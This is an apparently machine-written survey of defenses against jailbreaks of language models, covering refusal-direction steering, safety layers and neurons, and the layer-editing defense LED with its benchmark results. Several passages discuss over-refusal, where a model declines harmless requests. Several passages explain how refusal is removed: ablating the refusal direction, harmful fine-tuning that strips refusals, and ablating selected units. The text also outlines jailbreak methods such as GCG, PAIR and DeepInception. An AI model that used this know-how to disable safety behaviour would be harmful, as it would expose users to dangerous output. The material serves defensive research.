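# Inference-time editing of safety layers and sparse representations as a defense against jailbreaks

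## What an inference-time safety edit changes in a language model

Inference-time safety editing is a family of methods for defending large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. An inference-time edit changes some of the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer, but leaves the prompt and the model's parameters unchanged. Many other defenses screen or rewrite the prompt, or check the answer before the user sees it. Others retrain the model.

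*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, points out that inference-time safety edits can be deployed in fewer settings because they need access to the model's internals. A company can edit its own model, and a researcher can edit an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A customer who reaches a model only through a web service can't make these edits.

### One prompt, layer by layer

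*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless request that looks harmful. (Python is a programming language, and killing a process means stopping a running program.) The chat software first wraps the question in a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, 2024).

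Each layer computes an update from the tokens' vectors and adds it to them, so the results of earlier layers carry forward. Part of that computation, called attention, updates each token's vector using information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "process" can also reflect "kill" and "python". A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B produces 32 hidden states per token, about 131,000 numbers in all.

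The last token of the prompt matters most here. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, and its hidden state after the final layer determines the first token of the answer. The model converts that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The first token strongly affects the rest of the answer, which tends to comply if it opens with "Sure" and refuse if it opens with "I can't". Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes this finding as its starting point for measuring how deep such training reaches.

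Researchers tend to read hidden states at the end of the prompt. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, found that harmful and harmless prompts differ most at the last position. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) traces the signal to the markers that open the assistant's turn, which come last in a prompt that uses a chat template. The exact position varies by model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the last token for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama 3.1 8B. Both tokens belong to the template and come after the user's last word.

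### What safety training does, and what a jailbreak does to it

After its initial training, a language model continues text regardless of what the text asks for. Developers then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimizer adjusts the original model's parameters until its answers score well. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) gives a short account of this method. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) attributes to such training both substantial gains against harmful requests and exaggerated refusal of harmless ones. The python question is a harmless prompt that a model trained this way might refuse.

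A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse by changing the form of the request. Suppose an assistant has to refuse anything that is not about legal advice, a rule that Lee and colleagues use as an example. A user asks it to name two countries that use the euro, and it declines. The user then asks for a courtroom scene in which a lawyer wins the case by naming two such countries, and the assistant writes the scene, naming France and Spain. Real jailbreaks change the form of harmful requests with role play, ciphers, translation into rarely used languages, or strings of odd tokens that a search algorithm found.

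*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reviews an experiment by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues that separated two signals in a model's hidden states, one for whether the prompt is harmful and one for whether to refuse. Jailbreaks could suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place. If this holds widely, it is encouraging for defenses that edit hidden states, because the information needed for a refusal is still present and only the step from that information to the refusal has failed.

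### The refusal direction

Most of these defenses go back to one result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and recorded the hidden states near the end of each prompt. They averaged the states for each group and subtracted:

r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

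This is the difference-in-means method, and the vector r is the refusal direction. The method gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and researchers test the candidates on held-out prompts and keep the best. It needs little data. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* with 32 prompts of each kind.

A difference between two averages could be a mere correlate of refusal, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on it. First they removed the direction from the hidden states throughout the model:

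h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the edited one, and r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. The product r̂ · h measures how far h extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that component. After this edit, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer while the models processed harmless requests made them refuse those too; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Together, these results are much better evidence that the direction affects refusal than a correlation would be. Attackers and defenders can therefore use the same vector with opposite signs.

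Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only as a consequence. Later methods differ in which prompts they contrast to find the direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts refused prompts with answered ones, whatever their content. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, contrast harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The resulting vectors are all called "refusal direction" or something similar, but they don't necessarily coincide.

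*Minionese* also reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to requests that were merely incomplete. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). But when they steered the model along each direction, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. This suggests that choosing a better direction will not, by itself, stop a defense from refusing harmless requests.

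### The steering equation

Written in general form, the adding experiment is the basic operation of the field, activation steering:

h′ = h + αv

As before, h is the hidden state of one token after one layer, and h′ replaces it before the next layer runs. The steering vector v has as many entries as h and points toward the behavior the defender wants, which here is refusal. The steering strength α is a single number, which some papers write as λ.

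Suppose, for example, that a two-entry state is h = (−2, 5) and the steering vector is v = (1, 0), so only the first entry represents refusal. With α = 4, adding αv to h gives (2, 5), which moves the state from the answering side to the refusing side and leaves the second entry unchanged. Removing the v component instead would give (0, 5). In a real model, the steering vector usually has non-zero values almost everywhere, so the edit changes much more than refusal. Some methods therefore restrict it to a few dimensions or layers.

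Every layer after the edit computes from the altered state, and every later token can draw on it through attention. A defender therefore has to choose which layers and tokens to edit, as well as v and α. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, edit only the last prompt token at one layer and make no edits during generation, while AdaSteer edits all layers at every token position.

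The edit's strength, α, has no standard scale across models. Joad and colleagues needed α = 100 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, even though the vectors had length 1 in both cases, presumably because hidden states are typically much longer in Gemma. If α is too small, the edit does nothing, and if it is too large, the text loses coherence.

An inference-time safety edit is an activation edit, which changes hidden states while the model runs. A weight edit changes the parameters before deployment and lasts until someone undoes it. Ostermann and colleagues compare the parameters to a landscape that training reshapes, and one run of the model to a path across it that steering deflects. The practical advantage of an activation edit is that an operator can turn it down or off for each request.

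Some edits to a model's hidden states can also be made by changing its parameters. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction r from every hidden state is equivalent to altering the matrices whose outputs are added to those states, so that their outputs have no component along r. A defender who adds the same αv at every token of every prompt could get the same result by adding a constant term to that layer's parameters. An edit that depends on the prompt is harder to build into the parameters, and a yes-or-no test on the prompt requires a step that the original network does not contain.

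### Always on, gated, or scaled

The most useful thing to know about any of these defenses is how its edit depends on the prompt, which is often unclear from the defense's name.

In the simplest case, the edit does not depend on the prompt. The defender fixes v and α in advance and applies them to every prompt. Jailbreak Antidote, which edits a sparse set of dimensions, uses the same precomputed vector for a jailbreak and for a cooking question. Shen and colleagues describe their method as real-time adjustment, which is accurate in that an operator can change the strength while the system runs, but the method does not detect attacks. Many methods that their inventors call runtime jailbreak defenses likewise apply the same edit to every prompt without detecting attacks. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticize a group of methods for the same reason. These methods refine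 the vector, for example by subtracting the parts that cause false refusals, but still apply it to every prompt. As an example of the damage, the paper cites a model that refuses to say who created Superman.

A gate is the obvious remedy. It is a test on the prompt or its hidden states, with the result g = 1 (edit) or g = 0 (leave alone):

h′ = h + g · αv

Lee and colleagues built an early version, called CAST, which compares the hidden state with a stored pattern and applies the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. They demonstrate it on Qwen 1.5 Chat, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. With the vector always on, the model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate in place it answered, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. A gate fails when its test misses a jailbreak, because g in the equation is then 0 and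 the model has no more protection than before.

The third option makes the strength itself a function of the hidden state:

h′ = h + α(h) · v

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength steered some inputs too little and others too much. AdaSteer instead measures where each prompt lies along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction, and computes a separate strength for each direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) draws a similar distinction in recent work between deciding whether to steer, as CAST does, and adjusting how strongly to steer, as AdaSteer does. Wang and colleagues combine the two by rotating the hidden state toward safety, using an angle that grows with the estimated risk and is zero below a calibrated boundary.

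### How the tests keep score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. The defense success rate (DSR) is the share that do not, so the two add up to 100% when measured on the same prompts with the same judge. The judge is usually another language model that reads each answer and labels it.

ASR and DSR both depend on more than the defense. Hong and colleagues argue that an ASR depends on the model, the attack, the sample of prompts and the judge together, and results from three papers support this. For Llama 3.1 8B with no defense, Wang and colleagues report a DSR of 72.43% on harmful questions with no jailbreak, and Shen and colleagues report 63.1% on a collection of attacks. In AdaSteer's tests, which use a different collection of attacks, the same undefended model's DSR ranges from 0% on requests written in cipher to 67% on requests in other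 languages. Comparing DSRs across papers is therefore close to meaningless unless the set-ups match.

An attack can also fail because the model can't follow the request, which lowers the ASR without making the model safer. Hong and colleagues tested five open-weight models and found that in 20.3% of cases, the model answered the plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer after an attack had rewritten it. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model to follow. An edit that scrambles the output would also raise the DSR, which is one reason to test harmless requests too.

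Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure it with collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Some papers instead report a compliance rate, the share of these prompts that the model fully answers. Utility is the broader term for how well the model does on harmless tasks, including knowledge tests, mathematics and programming.

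The usual test of general answer quality is AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions. Two models answer each one, and a judge model gives the probability that it prefers the first model's answer to the second's. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. The public leaderboard compares each model with a version of GPT-4, but papers on steering usually compare the edited model with its undefended original. A model compared with itself scores 50%, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, so in these papers 50% means no change. Shen and colleagues describe the figure more loosely, as the percentage of harmless prompts on which the defense left performance unaffected. Read literally, their description would mean that a score of 50% shows the defense affected performance on half of the harmless prompts.

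Small departures from a 50% win rate deserve some suspicion. Dubois and colleagues told one model to answer either concisely or in detail, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their corrected version, which estimates the win rate for answers of equal length, narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. An edit that only makes answers longer could therefore score above 50% on the original version. The win rate is also insensitive to over-refusal. If an edited model refused 2% of the instructions, lost all of those comparisons and otherwise answered as before, its win rate would fall only from 50% to 49%.

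## Finding the layers and neurons that carry refusal

A defender who edits hidden states has to choose which layers to edit, and sometimes which units within them. Arditi and colleagues used trial and error to pick the refusal direction. Other researchers first try to find the parts of the model that produce refusals, hoping that editing those parts will improve safety more and damage other abilities less. Much of this work concerns the model's parameters and comes from research on a related problem, which is that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can remove its refusals. If a few layers or neurons carry refusal, a developer could freeze them during fine-tuning, and a defender would also know where to edit.

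### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argued that a short run of layers in the middle of a model contributes most to distinguishing harmful questions from ordinary ones. They located these layers by comparing hidden states, then refined the boundaries by scaling parameters.

For the comparison, they recorded the hidden state of the last token after every layer for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. They then drew random pairs, some with two harmless questions and some with one harmless and one harmful question, and measured the angle between each pair's hidden states. In the first few layers, the angles are about the same for both kinds of pairs. Then a gap opens and widens quickly before leveling off in the later layers. The layers where the gap is widening give a rough first range.

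A gap like this shows that the model represents the two groups of questions differently, but the difference may have nothing to do with refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on hidden states and found that they separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in models with no safety training as in the safety-trained models built from them. The scores were 0.907 to 0.944 without safety training and 0.946 to 0.976 with it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A range found by comparison alone might therefore be where the model represents the topic of a question.

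The scaling test instead uses the model's behavior to locate the safety layers. Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied all the parameters in a candidate range of layers by a constant, asked the model 731 harmless questions that sound dangerous, and counted the refusals. They assumed that amplifying the safety layers would make the model refuse more of these questions. They then extended the range one layer at a time. With a constant above 1, the count should rise while the added layers are safety layers and fall once irrelevant layers dilute the effect, so the peak marks the last safety layer. With a constant below 1, the lowest count marks it.

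Counting from layer 0, the published ranges are layers 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 of 18 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 of 32 in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The two Llama ranges lie entirely in the first half of the model, so "middle" describes them only loosely. Zhao, Li and colleagues used a different method, layer pruning, to probe layers in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*.

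Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to repeat the comparison and the scaling test on the same four models. In the comparison, the gap opened, widened and leveled off at nearly the same depths as before with nine new sets of harmful questions.

They could not reproduce the scaling test. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they counted by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and, separately, by having GPT-4 judge each answer. GPT-4's labels agreed closely with a human reader's. Neither count matched the published number of refusals for Llama 2 before any scaling, which suggests that at least part of the discrepancy comes from how the two groups counted. For Phi-3, the lowest count seemed to come at the last layer rather than at the published boundary.

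Li, Su and colleagues also replaced the 731 questions with two samples of the same size from OR-Bench, and the boundary moved. The counts for Llama 2 had several peaks, at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and those for Llama 3 peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28, depending on the questions. This suggests that the safety layers are not a fixed part of the model. Gemma's curve was too smooth to give a precise boundary even on the original questions.

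*SLDR* (2026), which deals with repairing fine-tuned models, offers a possible explanation. It uses a scaling probe to separate layers that raise refusals when strengthened from layers that lower them. If a model contains both kinds, the count can rise and fall several times as the range grows, so there is no reason to expect a single peak.

Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the published safety layers in each of four models and fine-tuned the remaining layers on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The models had refused over 92% of harmful prompts beforehand and refused at most 19% afterwards. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave results that they could not distinguish from these. An attacker can therefore remove refusal without changing the published safety layers. The original experiments used milder training data, so this result does not overturn their finding that freezing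 helps.

### Safety neurons

Some researchers study units smaller than a layer. After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is called a neuron, and Llama 2 7B has about 350,000 of them.

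*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) compares two versions of the same model, one trained only to follow instructions and the other trained further to prefer harmless answers. The training rescales neuron outputs and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so each neuron keeps its role and its activations can be compared across the two versions.

Their search method is called activation contrasting. The instruction-only version writes an answer to each prompt, and both versions then process that same prompt and answer. For each neuron, the researchers compute a change score over all the answer tokens:

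change score = √(mean of (a₁ − a₂)²)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's values in the two versions at the same token. The neurons with the highest scores are the candidates.

A neuron can change a lot during safety training without having much influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the candidates with dynamic activation patching, which copies values from the safety-trained version into the other version while it writes:

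1. Run the safety-trained version on the prompt and store the values of the candidate neurons.
2. Run the other version on the same prompt, overwriting its candidate neurons with the stored values and leaving all other neurons alone.
3. Take the next token from this patched run, append it to the text, and start again from step 1 with the longer text.

Earlier patching experiments mostly looked at a single predicted token. Repeating the patch across tokens matters here because a judge can only tell whether an answer is harmful after reading a good part of it.

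Patching the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons gave the instruction-only version over 90% of the safety of the safety-trained one. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama 2 7B, 4.4% in Mistral 7B and 2.9% in Gemma 7B. These percentages are not comparable with the roughly 5% that Jailbreak Antidote edits, which is a share of hidden-state dimensions. Patching 20,000 random neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions, had no effect, which is the best evidence that the search found neurons that matter for safety.

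The 90% figure slightly overstates the effect of patching in Gemma. A separate model rated the safety of each answer, with lower scores for safer answers. Patching moved Gemma's score from −8.2 to −12.6, while the safety-trained version scored −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the target score, but patching closed only 81% of the gap between the original and target scores. In Llama 2, patching closed the whole gap, moving the score from −2.4 to −12.0 against a target of −11.8.

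Dynamic activation patching tests where safety behavior is located in a model. It is not a practical defense, because it needs a safety-trained version of the model to copy from. Its results also suggest that safety neurons are hard to edit without affecting helpfulness. Chen and colleagues repeated their search with training for helpfulness and found around 15,000 neurons in common with the safety search. When they copied the values of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained version into the safety-trained one, the answers became more helpful and less safe in all three models. Copying in the other direction made answers safer and less helpful.

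### Do different prompts lead to the same place?

Chen and colleagues trained their models five times with different random seeds and found nearly the same neurons each time, with an overlap above 95%. But they did not vary the data. If safety neurons or safety layers are a fixed part of a model, a search with different harmful prompts should also find the same ones, and Li, Su and colleagues tested whether four published methods meet this standard. Besides the layer method, which they call SafeLayer, they examined three methods that score smaller units:

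- SNIP and Wanda, which they treat as one method, score single parameters by how much each affects the model's loss (SNIP) or its output (Wanda).
- SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of the weight matrices by how much the model's internal states change without them, and keeps those that matter for every harmful prompt. Its "neurons" include parts of the attention computation, so they are not the same as Chen and colleagues' neurons.
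- NLSR trains a small set of add-on weights for extra safety and keeps the largest ones.

For each of these three methods, they ran the search on ten sets of harmful prompts, the original set and nine new ones. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of units in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₉| / |S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ S₉|

The measure is 1 if all the selections are identical and 0 if no unit appears in every selection. The researchers then ran each search on harmless prompts to find a "utility region", removed that region from every selection, and measured the overlap again.

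A small example shows why the second measurement can be much lower. Suppose one set of prompts selects neurons 1 to 6 and another selects neurons 3 to 8. They share four neurons out of eight, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5. Now suppose three of the four shared neurons (3, 4 and 5) also matter for harmless prompts, so they are not specific to safety. Removing them leaves {1, 2, 6} and {6, 7, 8}, which share one neuron out of five, and the IoU falls to 0.2.

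The real results follow the same pattern:

| Method | Unit | Overlap (IoU) | Overlap without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single parameters | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single parameters | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Add-on weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Layers | No ranges to compare | No ranges to compare |

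The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs. NLSR's 0.01 comes from Mistral 7B, where the results of the ten searches barely overlapped. SafeLayer has no figure because the scaling test did not produce definite ranges.

These numbers look worse than they are, partly because IoU over ten selections is a strict measure. A parameter that nine of the ten searches select still counts as a disagreement. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's parameters would have practically nothing in common, whereas SNIP's top 1% in Llama 2 7B had an IoU of 0.29. At least 29% of each selection was therefore common to all ten, so there does seem to be a shared core. The drop after removing the utility region is harder to explain away, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that safety and helpfulness share neurons.

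The agreement also depends on how similar the prompts are. Li, Su and colleagues added the sets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, with the utility region removed. When the last set came from the same collection as most of the others, it lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, and the selections seemed to be converging. When they reversed the order, so that the original set from a different source came last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. A researcher who draws every sample from one collection could easily conclude wrongly that a method is stable.

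*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimistic results with a newer method. The method attaches a switch to each unit and uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to learn which switches to leave on, with a penalty that keeps their number small. The search selected 3.03% of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and 0.79% of neurons. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety and general utility rely on separate components.

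This only partly conflicts with the overlap results. The removal test shows that the model needs the selected units to refuse, which is stronger evidence than a high importance score. It does not show that these are the only such units, or that a search with other prompts would select them again. If refusal needs many parts working together, removing any of several different groups could break it.

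### Early, middle or varying layers

Researchers also disagree about which layers contain the safety neurons. The original SafeNeuron work placed them mostly in the first several layers, while Li, Yao and colleagues favored the middle layers. To investigate, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. They copied selected parameters from the safety-trained model into the other, then asked harmful questions that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

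MLPs mattered much more than attention. In the pair based on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals on 100 such questions, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. The MLP weights also brought over-refusal with them, with 33 refusals on 100 harmless questions, against 2 for attention. (Zong and colleagues chose harmless questions on which the two models differed, so the figure overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use.)

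To find the depth, they divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that restored the most refusals. They did this for both pairs on three collections of harmful questions, and the block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. This is the main evidence for a mid-network location, but it is weaker than that agreement suggests. On one of the collections, five blocks tied in the Qwen pair and no single block restored any refusals in the Llama pair, so a tie-break rule determined the first block in both searches. On the 100-question set for the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 alone restored 13 refusals, only two more than layers 20 to 23.

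Copying half of the network at a time gave inconsistent results too. In the Qwen pair, the second half restored 44 refusals on the 100 questions, while the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, restored 24. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on one collection, but the second half restored none.

The value of a block also depends on which others are already in place, so it is hard to give any one layer a fixed share of refusal. On the 100 questions, six blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced that to 61. Zong and colleagues saw at least one such drop in five of their six original searches, and the block responsible differed between searches.

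In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to the idea of a fixed safety layer, arguing that the most informative layers vary between models and between prompts in the same model. At each layer, they ranked harmless and harmful reference prompts by their distance from a new prompt and checked whether the nearest one was harmless or harmful. Ordinary prompts stayed close to the harmless references throughout. Prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack, moved back and forth, tending to look harmful around layers 16 to 20 and drifting toward the harmless references after about layer 22. A detector that reads only one layer could therefore catch some jailbreaks and miss others.

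This is a good argument against reading a single layer, but it doesn't establish where a defender should edit. A jailbreak may look most harmful at one layer, while changing the hidden state affects the answer most at another. The transplants test something different, which is whether particular weights can carry refusal into a model that lacks it. Some of the disagreement about depth probably comes from treating these three questions as one.

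### Why an edit can work without a stable location

The overlap study looked for safety in a model's parameters, and Li, Su and colleagues did not examine hidden states. An activation edit changes a hidden state, which is the running sum of the layers' updates. If the part of the sum that leads to refusal is too small, a defender can add to it without knowing which neurons normally produce it. This is why Arditi and colleagues could make a model refuse harmless requests by adding one vector at one layer.

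There may also be many places where an edit works. In models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning, Lee, Lee and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state at one layer with the state from the undamaged model. Refusal returned abruptly once they did this deep enough, at around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning, the model lost its refusals again, but the replacement now worked only from layer 27 or 28 because the damage was in later layers. A jailbreak doesn't change the parameters, so the layers after an edit still work as trained, and a defender has more choice of where to edit than in this experiment.

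A defender can therefore tune the choice of layer, but a layer chosen on one set of prompts may be a poor choice for another. In the scaling test, the best boundary for Llama 3 moved from layer 13 to layer 28 depending on the questions.

Unstable localization is a bigger problem when a small edit is meant to spare harmless requests. Editing only 5% of the neurons can still change much of the model's other behavior if most of those neurons also serve helpfulness, as they did in Chen and colleagues' models.

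## Editing selected layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues turned their layer-pruning probe into a defense called Layer-specific Editing (LED). LED uses the probe to choose a few layers and then changes their weights once, before deployment. It is a weight edit, though researchers often group it with runtime defenses. This section includes LED because it is the natural comparison for two later defenses that act on selected layers at runtime.

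### Layer-specific Editing

The probe removes a run of consecutive layers and checks whether the shortened model answers a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues ran it on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, removing at most half of the model and always keeping layer 0. Each time the shortened model gave a harmful answer, they added one to the count of every removed layer. They labeled the layers with the highest counts as safety layers. With layers 3 to 5 removed, for example, Llama 2 7B answered some requests it had previously refused.

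The safety layers found this way are early ones, layers 2 to 6 in Mistral 7B and 4 to 6 in Llama 2 7B. The scaling test described earlier put Llama 2's safety layers at 6 to 14, so the two methods share only layer 6. The probe calls for some caution because early layers also help the model process the prompt. With layers 4 to 7 removed, Llama 2 produced rambling text about being an AI assistant, which counted as a failed jailbreak. A layer that matters for refusal can therefore get a low count because removing it makes the output incoherent.

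The second step looks for later layers that already favor a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues gave the model 500 jailbreak prompts and applied its final decoder, which normally turns the last hidden state into token scores, to the hidden states of earlier layers. They then computed a toxic score for each layer:

toxic score = (score of the harmful token) / (highest score of any token)

The harmful token is the one the full model produces, such as "Sure". In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, so its toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers that average above 0.5 are targeted for editing, even if their highest-scoring token is a refusal. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a different rule, which divides the highest score of any refusal token by the highest score overall and selects layers below 0.5. The example layer would score 1 on that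 measure, so it would not be selected. For both Mistral and Llama 2, the published targets are layers 29 to 31, the last three.

The third step is the edit. It leaves the target layers' own weights alone, because Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone could erase all the harmful knowledge in them. Instead, it trains the safety layers, plus layers 13 to 15, so that the hidden states arriving at the target layers decode to a refusal. For each target layer t, the training minimizes

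loss = −log P(safe answer | harmful prompt, hₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at layer t. The loss is small when the model, read from that layer, gives the safe answer a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning applies a loss like this only to the final output. The training data were 200 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested LED against five attacks. The table gives the ASR before and after the edit.

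| Attack | How it builds the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a string of odd tokens to append | 100% → 10.9% | 43.3% → 0% |
| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly | 85.0% → 8.1% | 2.1% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm | 100% → 11.2% | 26.5% → 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Has a language model vary hand-written jailbreaks | 100% → 13.4% | 23.5% → 0.9% |
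| DeepInception | Wraps the request in nested fictional scenes | 100% → 13.1% | 8.7% → 0.9% |

Mistral had much room for improvement because, without a defense, it answered 64.8% of harmful requests even when they contained no jailbreak. LED reduced that to 0%. It appeared to lower general response quality only slightly. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a judge model scores out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama 2 from 6.55 to 6.48. On Just-Eval, which rates answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and depth, Mistral fell from 3.44 to 3.28 and Llama 2 stayed at 3.17.

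LED did not always beat other defenses by a large margin. SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusal tokens during generation, kept the success rates of the five attacks on Mistral between 12.5% and 18.6%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.89. Asking the model whether its own answer was harmful worked better than LED against AutoDAN (8.7%) but much worse against DeepInception (60.3%).

### Which layers to edit

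The most informative experiment in the LED paper varies the edited layers in Mistral and keeps the rest of the method the same:

| Edited layers | AutoDAN | DeepInception | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 17.7% | 39.9% | 13.3% | 12.3% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 24.8% | 43.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.8% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 78.4% | 7.04 |
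| 2–9 | 6.5% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11.2% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% | 13.4% | 6.78 |

Editing layers 2 to 9 gives the lowest ASR for three of the four attacks, but also the lowest MT-Bench score, 6.64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to oversensitivity to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They recommend moving three of the eight edited layers to the middle of the model, which recovers most of the lost score but lets a few more attacks through.

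The single-layer results fit less well with the idea of safety layers. Layer 13 is not one of Mistral's safety layers, yet editing it alone stopped most attacks and lowered the MT-Bench score less than editing layer 4 did. The pruning probe therefore did not identify every layer where editing works. Editing more layers is not reliably better either. Editing layers 2 to 6 together with 26 to 28 was less effective than editing layer 4 alone against PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, and it resulted in a lower MT-Bench score.

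### LED in other researchers' tests

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), a group led from ShanghaiTech University, later used LED as a baseline for their own weight edits in *DELMAN* and reported less favorable results for LED. They wrote their own version of LED because, they said, it had no official code. They trained it on 200 requests from another collection, HarmBench, and tested it with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on HarmBench and three other collections.

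The protection held up, with average ASR falling from 82.1% to 8.8% on Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama with little safety training, and from 23.2% to 2.6% on Llama 2 7B. But MT-Bench scores also fell, from 6.77 to 3.70 for Vicuna and from 6.89 to 5.80 for Llama 2. Vicuna did nearly as well as before on reading comprehension, reasoning and five other tasks, so most of the damage seems to be in open-ended conversation, which those tasks hardly measure.

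In *EVA*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to three more models. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.93 to 7.09 on Mistral 7B, from 7.79 to 7.29 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.82 to 7.87 on Qwen2.5 7B. The drop on Mistral is over four times the one reported in the original paper.

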